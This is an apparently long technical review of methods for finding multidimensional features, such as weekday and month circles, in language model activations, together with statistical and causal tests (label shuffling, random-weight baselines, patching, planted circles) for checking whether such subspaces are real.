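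MCQA gives better evidence that the directions matter, because the centres alone do so badly on it. It is less clear that the directions must differ from region to region. PCA, which uses the same directions everywhere, scored 78 per cent on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama. The single factor analyser may have failed because it had too few directions, at most 50.

In a separate steering test, the researchers pushed activations towards the centres of the large mixtures' regions and had a language model grade the resulting text. The median score was about twice that of SAE latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, though the result was weaker at Llama's layer 8. The text was usually somewhat less fluent. The test used only the centres, so it doesn't show whether the subspaces are useful.

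### Two terms against dozens

Shafran and colleagues' most striking comparison is about interpretability. They write an activation's reconstruction as a sum of vectors $v_i$ and compute the share of their total length that belongs to interpretable ones:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{interpretable}}\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert} .$$

Over 50 activations for each method, the average score was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs. But an MFA's sum has only two terms, the centre $\mu_k$ and the offset $W_k\hat z$, while an SAE's sum has one for each active latent. If the centre has length 8 and the offset has length 5, the score is 0.62 when the centre is interpretable, even if the offset isn't. SAEs don't have this advantage, because dozens of latents each have to be interpretable separately.

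The score may also count length in the centre that has nothing to do with its theme, because every centre includes the overall mean unless one subtracts it first. An SAE can put the mean in its constant offset, which the score leaves out.

The tests for the terms also differed. For an MFA's offset, graduate students compared the activation with its ten nearest neighbours in the region's subspace and with the ten farthest points. The offset passed if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker among the far points. This tests the subspace's ten directions together. For an SAE latent, a language model judged whether an automatically written description was relevant to the token and its context. A good latent can fail this test if its description is poor.

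A fairer comparison would use the same test for MFAs and SAEs. It could find each activation's nearest neighbours according to its SAE latents, or describe and judge each of the ten directions in an MFA region separately. The second option would disadvantage MFAs because their individual directions are determined only up to rotation. The reported gap mainly shows that a region and an offset are much easier to read than a long list of latents. It doesn't show that an MFA has separated the features within the activation.

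### Dividing the whole space at once

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for one rotation of the whole activation space that divides it into perpendicular subspaces. Each activation has a component in every subspace, rather than being assigned to a group. Ideally, each subspace would hold one variable, such as the current token, the previous token or the position in the text.

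Huang and Hahn's reasoning starts with mutually exclusive features. The previous token can't be both "the" and "under", so a model can store all the possible previous tokens in one small subspace with little interference. Position and previous token occur together, so keeping them perpendicular would reduce interference between them. Huang and Hahn compare each group of mutually exclusive features to one multidimensional feature, as Engels and colleagues define it.

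To find the rotation $R$, they minimise the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each subspace:

$$\min_R\ \frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\min_{m\neq n}\bigl\lVert (Rh_n)^{(s)}-(Rh_m)^{(s)}\bigr\rVert\quad\text{with}\quad R^\top R=I .$$

Here $(Rh_n)^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in subspace $s$. If a subspace holds only the previous token, activations with the same previous token are close together there. If it mixes the previous token with position, activations must match on both to be close, so close neighbours are rarer.

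The objective also has a rough interpretation in terms of information. Distances to nearest neighbours indicate a distribution's entropy, and a rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged. Lowering the entropies of the separate subspaces therefore makes the subspaces less dependent on one another.

Huang and Hahn's method determines the number of subspaces during training by merging pairs that still share too much information. For GPT-2 small, they began with 32-dimensional subspaces. In a toy network with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, merging produced two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group.

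The researchers tested the GPT-2 result on computations that earlier work had traced. In one, the model is given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue it with a number above 32. The method had found 13 subspaces at layer 9. The researchers replaced the activation in one subspace at a time with its value from a prompt where the war began in 1701. Doing this to one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by about 30 percentage points, while none of the others lowered it by more than 5.4 points.

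They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 when one subspace has nearly all of it. Averaged over five tests, with and without adjustments for the subspaces' size and variance, the scores were:

| Source of the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.56 |
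| PCA, better of two versions | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

This is a rare direct comparison between subspaces found from activations and subspaces found by clustering latents. Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using these same five tests, which favours their method, but 22 of the 24 settings scored above 0.56. Their method's lead isn't uniform, because the SAE clusters did better on two of the tests before the adjustments for size and variance.

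The method also found subspaces with somewhat separate roles in larger models. Huang and Hahn wrote prompts that make a false claim, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then ask which Nobel Prize he won. The model can repeat the claim or answer "Physics" from memory. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching one 256-dimensional subspace affected the model's use of remembered facts but not its use of the prompt's claim, and patching a 64-dimensional subspace did the opposite. Nobody has traced these computations in detail, so this result is harder to check than the one for GPT-2.

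There are too few perpendicular subspaces to give every feature as small as the weekdays its own. A 768-dimensional space has room for 24 perpendicular 32-dimensional subspaces, or 384 planes, while superposition allows many thousands of features. The weekday plane would probably lie inside the subspace for the current token. Huang and Hahn want finer divisions and couldn't clearly interpret some of the small subspaces. But their split might help remove background. A researcher could keep the current-token subspace, discard the rest, and look for smaller planes inside it.

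### Dictionaries with blocks of directions

Superposition calls for thousands of overlapping subspaces, with only a few active at once. An SAE can represent this if each of its units is a block of directions instead of a single one. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such networks block-sparse featurizers. They model an activation as

$$x=\sum_{g\in S} z_gD_g+\epsilon ,$$

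where $S$ is the small set of active blocks, the rows of $D_g$ span block $g$'s subspace and $z_g$ is the position within it. Two of their three versions keep a fixed number of blocks, those with the largest $\lVert z_g\rVert$, and set the rest to zero.

They derive this from a simple assumption about features. Suppose each feature is absent from most inputs and, when present, is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball in its subspace. The most probable explanation of an activation then minimises

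$$\tfrac12\lVert x-zD\rVert^2+\lambda\times(\text{number of active blocks}) .$$

A block counts the same toward sparsity wherever the activation lies within it, so once a block covers the weekday plane, adding directions around the circle brings no benefit. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that an SAE can represent sums of rays, while a block dictionary can represent sums of whole subspaces.

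Fel and colleagues' best-matching blocks explained 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's variance on artificial data in which each point was a sum of several known shapes. An ordinary SAE explained about 53 per cent. An MFA in its published form broke up or collapsed the shapes, as one would expect, because it assigns each point to only one region. The data matched the block model's assumptions very closely, so the test shows how these methods perform if activations are built this way, but it doesn't show that activations are built this way.

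The team then studied vision models. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that blocks with room for 16 dimensions rarely used more than about four, and conclude that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions. In the image classifier InceptionV1, several neurons that respond to curves at different angles read from one continuous shape. This resembles how an SAE tiles the weekday circle.

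Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found that blocks can split features too. They summed four features at a time from a set of 128, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. The best block for each feature explained 77 per cent of its variance on average, whether or not features tended to occur together. The older approach of grouping an SAE's latents after training still explained 65 per cent when features were independent and 59 per cent when they weren't.

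When a feature split, two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of it. Features split even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. With eight blocks active instead of four, every feature split. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also found blocks that combined up to three separate one-dimensional features. A block with three active dimensions is therefore not good evidence of a three-dimensional feature, and some of the visual concepts that seem to have two to four dimensions may be several one-dimensional features merged in one block. In the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, they found that most features were divided among several blocks.

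### Block dictionaries on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi found a promising result for months in a language model. They trained a dictionary of blocks on Mistral 7B with a penalty that lets each block use fewer dimensions when it needs fewer. In the block most responsible for months, the average activations for the 12 months formed a complete ring in calendar order, while an ordinary SAE spread the months over many latents.

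They also report that two of the eight blocks that respond to month names contribute 67 per cent of those blocks' total strength, while the top 12 of 77 SAE latents contribute 28 per cent. These figures are less convincing than the ring, because two out of eight is a larger share than 12 out of 77, and a block has more directions than a latent. On GPT-2, the blocks reduced absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

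*Negative Results on Group SAEs*, by one of the researchers behind the original weekday result, describes an earlier, less successful attempt. The team put latents into pairs, hoping each pair would learn a plane, and replaced the usual sparsity penalty with the sum, over pairs, of $\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2}$. On artificial circles, each pair instead learned two copies of the same direction.

The copies arise because they reduce the penalty. One latent with strength 1 has a penalty of 1, but two identical latents with strength 0.5 give the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 0.71. An extra penalty on similar directions within a pair prevented these copies, but several pairs still shared each plane, and the team never solved that problem.

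On layer 7 of GPT-2, both the paired and the ordinary SAE used many latents to represent weekdays and months. The paired latents more often responded to several neighbouring months, and about half of the 25 most active ones were paired with each other, so the pairing had some effect. But the author found no very interesting new multidimensional structure, and thought that clustering an ordinary SAE's latents might well have found the same examples.

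Unlike the newer block dictionaries, the paired SAEs kept latents non-negative, which may be important. One pair could reach only a wedge of its plane, so a full circle needed several pairs. Fel and colleagues allow negative values and found that this mattered. But the non-negativity constraint can't be the whole explanation for feature splitting, because Jerpelea and Ananthram's blocks also allow negative values and still split features.

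The author also has a more basic doubt about learning dictionaries this way. Before the first layer, each token has one fixed embedding. An SAE with one latent per token would reconstruct every embedding perfectly with a single active latent, yet the embeddings contain many planes, including one with a rough weekday circle. An objective that rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction therefore doesn't favor finding those planes. A researcher could find the circle by directly comparing the embeddings of the seven day names, but would have to think of doing so.

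### Whether anyone has tried the full sequence

None of these studies conditions on chosen tokens, subtracts an SAE's reconstruction and then applies subspace clustering to a language model's activations. Vielhaben and colleagues conditioned on a class and clustered by subspace, but on images and without subtracting a reconstruction. The small mixtures for RAVEL and MCQA used local subspaces on a conditioned set of prompts, also without subtraction.

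Engels and colleagues did something similar with their day-addition prompts, but they subtracted features by regression instead of with an SAE. Only one large feature remained, so PCA was enough to find it without clustering. The harder case, where several unknown planes remain after an imperfect subtraction, is still untested.

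## Testing whether a subspace is a feature the model uses

Suppose one of these methods returns a plane in which the days of the week form a ring. The ring may be a feature that the model uses, or it may come from the small number of days, the way PCA projects smooth data, or the wording of the prompts. Each of these alternatives needs its own test. The quickest tests should come first, because shuffling labels takes seconds, while training a new SAE can take days.

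### Counting dimensions and shuffling labels

Any seven points fit in a six-dimensional space, just as any three points fit in a plane. The average activations for the seven days of the week therefore vary in at most six dimensions, and those for the 12 months in at most 11, however the model represents them. Finding that six components explain all the variance between the day averages is not evidence of a low-dimensional feature.

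Even a large share of variance in the top two components needs to be compared with a baseline. For seven unrelated points spread evenly across 768 dimensions, the top two components would hold a little over a third of the variance, and the share can be much higher if activations generally vary more in some directions than in others. The average activations for seven unrelated but equally common words would be a fair baseline.

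A fitted circle can be even more misleading. In six dimensions, a linear map can send seven averages to any positions, so a probe trained on them will find a perfect circle with the days in any order. Engels and colleagues fitted their circles using only the top five principal components, but on seven averages such a probe would still explain five sixths of the variance in a randomly ordered circle. They fitted it to 49 activations, but these fall into seven groups, so the probe keeps much of its freedom to fit the days in any order.

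The order of the days is better evidence. There are 360 ways to arrange seven names around a circle, counting mirror images as the same, so calendar order appears by chance once in 360 times. To test this, a researcher can reassign the names in all 5,040 possible ways, repeat the fit each time, and count how often it is as good as the original. Fourteen of these assignments only rotate or flip the calendar, so they fit equally well, and the p-value can't be lower than 14 in 5,040, or one in 360. For months, the limit is about one in 20 million.

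A 1 in 360 probability of seeing the days in order by chance is weak evidence if the researcher has looked at many plots. The top four components can be paired in six ways, so a model with 32 layers gives 192 plots. If the plots were independent, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one showed the days in order. The real chance is lower because neighbouring layers are similar, but the researcher should still fix the layer and axes in advance or repeat the whole search for every shuffle.

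The spacing needs checking too. If a model mainly separates working days from the weekend, the days could be in the right order but with Monday to Friday bunched together. Shuffling the labels can also test the spacing, using the correlation between how far apart two days are in the plane and how many days apart they are on the calendar.

### Arcs and rings from smooth data

Years, temperatures and character counts have many more values than weekdays, and the average activations for those values often lie along a smooth curve. PCA produces such a curve from almost any data that vary smoothly, which statisticians call the horseshoe effect.

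In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) explain the effect using 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, then plotted the members so that the distances between them roughly matched these rates. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party, although their explanation assumes only a left-to-right order within each party.

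The bend appears when distances are informative only for nearby points. Diaconis and colleagues use a distance of $1-e^{-d}$ between two members who are $d$ apart on the political scale. This levels off as $d$ grows, so all pairs of members who are far apart look about equally different. On a straight line, the distance between the two ends would equal the sum of the steps between them. Here it is much less, so the line has to bend.

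Random data can do the same. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) applied PCA to a point that took 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. At step $t$ of $n$, component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. Apart from scale, the first two components are

$$x=\cos(\pi t/n),\qquad y=\cos(2\pi t/n)=2x^2-1 ,$$

which is a neat parabola. They hold about 61 and 15 per cent of the variance. Someone could easily take this for a curved feature in a plane, but the walk sets off in a new direction at every step. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, describe the same problem in neuroscience, where PCA finds oscillations in signals that are merely smooth.

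Repeating the PCA on half the range of values can distinguish a random walk from a real arc in a plane. Half of a random walk is another random walk, so it gives another full parabola, and the second component again has a quarter of the first one's variance. A real arc gets straighter when cut in half, so this ratio falls from 0.19 for a semicircle to 0.04 for a quarter circle.

For a smooth curve to close into a ring, the last value must also be similar to the first, and the statistics of text alone can produce that similarity. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the chance of two months appearing near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year, PCA on word embeddings gives a ring. The researchers found this ring in embeddings built from word counts in Wikipedia, though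 these embeddings don't compute anything with months. The ring remained when the researchers removed every co-occurrence of two months, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also depend on the season.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one that produces the circle of fifths in embeddings of musical chords. A ring of months in a language model is therefore a real property of its representation, but we would expect to find it even if the model never calculated a date.

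The theory also suggests that representing weekdays takes more than one plane. The seven weekday averages span six dimensions, which split into three planes. From one day to the next, the angle changes by one seventh of a turn in the first plane, two sevenths in the second and three sevenths in the third. The first plane usually has the most variance, so PCA shows its simple ring first. The other two planes belong to the same feature, because a day's position in the first plane fixes its position in both of them. If they hold much variance, the feature has up to six dimensions.

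### Repeating the search

A plane that passes these tests may still depend on one run of the algorithm or one collection of text. The researcher should repeat the search with new random seeds and new text, and compare the resulting subspaces. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two $k$-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

$$\frac1k\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2 .$$

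The overlap between two $k$-dimensional subspaces is 1 when they are the same and averages $k/d$ when they are random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space. For planes in GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, that average is 0.0026.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that a subspace can reappear across SAE seeds even when its latents don't, so comparing subspaces is fairer than comparing single latents. But their subspace was so large that it would capture about 60 per cent of anything, so the same agreement between two planes would be much stronger evidence.

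For real activations, 0.0026 is too low a baseline. When a few directions hold most of the variance, PCA tends to return them whatever the topic, so planes for unrelated concepts can overlap a lot. The weekday planes from two text samples should therefore overlap much more with each other than with planes found the same way for colours or months.

The last comparison is with neighbouring conditioned sets, which for weekdays could be abbreviations such as "Mon" or day names in sentences with a different structure. A plane that appears only after "Two days from" probably reflects that prompt more than weekdays in general. Clusters of activations need these checks too, since even Rumbelow's exemplar regions changed with the order of the text.

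### Untrained models and Gaussian data

A search can return convincing groups even from a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe what each latent responded to, then scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, although the gap was wider for the smallest models.

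The scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. In the random models, where a word always starts from the same vector, the latents mostly responded to one or a few words. Latents in the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. So a cluster that is easy to name is weak evidence that the model learned anything, especially if one word accounts for the cluster.

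Two randomised versions of the model are useful for testing a weekday ring. In one, every weight is random, so the seven names start from unrelated vectors. Clustering can still separate the names, but they should be in calendar order no more often than chance. The other version keeps the trained embeddings and randomises everything else. Since the embeddings of some models already contain a rough weekday ring, this version may show one too. If the trained model's ring at layer 8 looks no better than that one, it could be left over from the embeddings. Later layers might still use it, but the earlier layers needn't have done anything to create it.

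Comparing the real activations with Gaussian data that has the same mean and covariance tests for a different mistake. PCA depends only on the covariance, so it gives the same components for both datasets. Dyer and Kording show this with three datasets that have the same components: a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

The researcher should run the full procedure on as many Gaussian points as there are activations. K-subspaces will return ten planes from a single cloud if set to find ten, so the groups in the real data need to fit their planes clearly better than the Gaussian groups do. A ring should also have a hole in the middle. A thin ring has no points within half the root-mean-square distance from its centre, while a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud has about 22 per cent of its points there.

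### Measuring irreducibility

A ring with a hole may still reduce to simpler features, or so nearly reduce that the plane adds little. Engels and colleagues measure this with two indices, one for each way that a feature can be reducible. The separability index is

$$S(f)=\min I(a;b) ,$$

where the minimum is over all rotations that split the feature $f$ into parts $a$ and $b$. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if some rotation makes them independent, so a high value counts in favour of a multidimensional feature.

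The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line or, in higher dimensions, a hyperplane:

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\ P\Bigl(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Bigr).$$

Engels and colleagues use $\epsilon=0.1$. A high mixture index suggests that one direction is often close to inactive, as in the dog breed example, so a low index is evidence that the subspace is a multidimensional feature.

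In two dimensions they compute the indices as follows:

1. Centre the points and scale them so that their root-mean-square length is $\sqrt2$.
2. Rotate the points to 1,000 different angles. At each angle, sort them into a 40-by-40 grid that covers a 6-by-6 square, and calculate the mutual information from the share of points in each cell.
3. Take the lowest of the 1,000 values as the separability index.
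4. For the mixture index, replace the sharp edges of the band with smooth ones and run 10,000 steps of gradient descent to find the band that holds the most points, sharpening the edges along the way.

If the seven days of the week were equally common and lay at the corners of a regular heptagon, their separability index would be 1.95 bits. Their mixture index would be two sevenths, because the narrow band used to compute it can hold at most two corners. A Gaussian cloud would have a separability index of zero and a mixture index of about 8 per cent.

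Neither of these values depends on the labels, so swapping Monday with Thursday doesn't change them. Seven tight clusters can also have high mutual information even if their positions are meaningless.

Small samples inflate the separability index. With 49 points, most occupied cells of the grid contain a single point, so one coordinate seems to predict the other almost perfectly. Forty-nine points from a Gaussian, whose true value is zero, would score about 3 bits, which is more than a perfect heptagon would score. A template with 49 prompts therefore needs a coarser grid, more prompts, or at least a comparison with Gaussian samples of the same size.

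For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues calculated both indices on four pairs of neighbouring principal components and averaged them. They then ranked all 1,000 clusters of latents by $(1-M_\epsilon)\times S$:

| Cluster | Rank by the product | Rank by an alternative score |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 9 | 8 |
| Years of the twentieth century | 15 | 12 |
| Months | 28 | 105 |

The product of the two indices put all three known circles in the top 3 per cent, so it is useful for deciding which plots to look at first. But 25 other clusters scored higher than months, including one centred on the word "such", and nobody has shown that they are multidimensional features. The ranking also depends heavily on how the indices are combined. Months fell to 105th under the alternative score, which uses the worse of a cluster's ranks on the two indices.

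*From Directions to Regions* fits a mixture of factor analysers, in which every region is a Gaussian and so separable by definition. The fitted Gaussian can't provide evidence of a ring, but the activations assigned to the region can. A researcher can project them onto the region's directions and calculate the indices from the resulting points. Some of the cloud may be missing because its points were assigned to neighbouring regions, which can create dependence between the coordinates. To account for this, it is best to sample artificial points from the whole fitted mixture, assign them to regions in the same way, and compare their indices with those of the real activations.

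### Patching weekdays and months

None of the tests so far involves the model's output, so a subspace can pass them even if the model doesn't use it to answer questions. GPT-2 has clear circles for weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

To find out whether Mistral and Llama use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the day or month in the middle of a run. They fitted a linear map $B$ that reads a day's position on the circle from its activation. For a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is", they replaced the activation at "Monday" with

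$$h^*=\bar h+B^+\bigl(c(\alpha')-B\bar h\bigr).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over all the prompts, $c(\alpha')$ is the new day's position on an ideal circle, and $B^+$ turns a change of position back into a change of activation. If the model uses the circle, changing Monday to Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. Everything outside the circle's plane is set to its average, so the model can't recover the original day from elsewhere in that activation.

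They ran 294 of these tests for weekdays and 1,584 for months on each model. In the early layers, changing only the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. Changing the circle usually worked better than replacing the top five principal components. The effect was strongest for weekdays, and it disappeared after about layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

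They also moved Mistral's activation to points on and off the circle, at different angles and distances from the centre. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is stronger evidence than moving the activation between seven known points, because a model that only detected seven separate vectors would be unlikely to respond to angle in this way.

Patching can also show whether a plane works outside the conditions in which someone found it. An example is the comparison in Mistral between the circle from the 49 templated prompts and the plane from latent clustering. The table gives the average logit (the model's raw score) of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect:

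| Circle fitted at layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the prompts' top five components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Within the plane from latent clustering | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the first circle typically made the new answer about 13 times as likely as the original one, and the second about seven times. At layer 6, the first circle left the two answers equally likely, while the second still made the new answer about ten times as likely.

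The first circle may have relied on details of the 49 prompts and on information that layers 7 and 8 had only just written. A plane fitted to a narrow set of prompts can therefore work very well at the layer where it was fitted and fail two layers away. This is one comparison on one task, but it is a good reason to test any template-based plane on other layers and differently worded sentences.

Patching also needs controls, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. The researcher should therefore also move activations by the same distance in random planes and in planes for other concepts. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday and saw the output probabilities change smoothly. This is evidence that the path between the averages matters, but it doesn't isolate a plane, because the averages can differ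 in many directions.

### Reading the circle and computing with it

A successful patch shows that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that they calculate by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then turns 14 into February.

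The model does the calculation at the final token in layer 18. The month circle is easy to find earlier in the prompt, at the word "August". But at the final token, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

They then moved the result of the calculation between tasks. When they patched the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they patched a result from the month question into a plain sum, the model completed the sum with 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in more than 60 per cent of cases, and the patch never made the model output a month.

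Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's feed-forward neurons, perform the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They represent the sum with circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic. When Feucht and colleagues changed these circles, the model's answers changed as predicted, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, so the model may use more than these circles.

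This is consistent with the earlier patching, because changing the circle at "August" changes the month that goes into the sum, whatever method the model uses to add. But it weakens the claim by Engels and colleagues that the calendar circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, although the newer study covers only one model, which differs slightly from theirs. To show that a model computes with a circle, researchers need to find the circle at the token and layer where the model does the calculation, and rule out other methods that would give the same answer.

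### Planting a circle of known size

The tests above can reject a false finding, but they can't show that a search missed a feature, because that requires knowing which features are there. Existing tests with known features use entirely artificial activations. Bhalla and colleagues built theirs from 48 known shapes, and SynthSAEBench uses 16,384 known single directions, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). A more realistic test, proposed here, would add a known circle to real activations.

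Choose a random plane with perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of $V$, and a set of tokens to carry the feature. Give each of these tokens an angle $\theta$ and change its activation to

$$h'=h+r\,V\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The next step is to run the search without giving it the plane or the angles, and to measure the overlap between the best plane it returns and the true one. The test's result is the smallest radius $r$ at which the search reliably succeeds. Runs with $r=0$ show how often the search reports a circle when there is none.

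The random-matrix estimate gives a rough idea of how large the circle's radius must be for PCA to find it. With the even background used earlier for GPT-2 small, and 20,000 activations that all carry the circle, PCA should begin to find it at a radius of about 0.16. If only one activation in ten carries it, the radius has to be about 0.5. With an uneven background whose 30 largest directions have an average variance of 1, the circle would need a radius of about 1.4 to stand out among them. Tests on real activations would show which estimate is closest.

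Clustering latents requires training a new SAE after planting the circle, because an SAE trained earlier has no latents for it. To avoid training an SAE for each radius, the researcher could plant several dozen circles at once, each with its own plane, radius and tokens. Some circles should have angles in seven tight groups and others should have evenly spread angles, because sparse subspace clustering can split tight groups apart.

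A planted circle is probably easier to find than a natural one, since it is unrelated to the rest of the activation. The test would be harder if the circle's angles partly depended on the topic, or if its plane were close to the strongest background directions. The test also covers only detection, because the model has never learned to use the planted circle.

### How the two routes do on these tests

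Neither route does better on every test:

| Test | Clustering latents | Clustering a conditioned set |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | nobody chose the labels in advance, but there are thousands of clusters to look through | quick to run, but the template may have helped to create the order |
| New seeds and text | single latents change, though their plane may not | no SAE seed to vary, but the plane can depend on the prompts |
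| Random weights | a new SAE for each random model | new activations only |
| Gaussian data and indices | plenty of points, but the SAE affects their shape | no effect from an SAE, but often too few points |
| Patching at the same layer | slightly weaker | slightly stronger |
| Patching at a nearby layer | still works | failed in the one comparison |
| Planted circle | a new SAE, unless one run covers many circles | a new clustering run for each radius |

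The second column assumes that the researcher didn't subtract an SAE's reconstruction. If they did, the random-weight and planted tests need new SAEs in both columns.

An SAE affects the shape because a reconstruction from a single active latent always lies along that latent's direction. Seven latents that are active one at a time will produce seven rays, even if the original activations filled the plane evenly. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem for the Mistral weekdays by also projecting the model's own activations onto the plane, where they still formed a circle. Researchers should do the same for clusters of latents before calculating the indices.
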